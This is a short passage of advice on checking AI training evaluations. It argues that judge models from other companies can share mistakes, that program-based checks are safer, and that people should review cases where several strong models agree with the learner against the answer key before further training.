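Using a judge from another company helps, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment, such as running a program to see whether it works, are safer. Where no such check exists, someone should read the failures on which several strong models agree with the learner and disagree with the answer key. This should happen before the next round of training, because patches for these failures are the most likely to teach a mistake.
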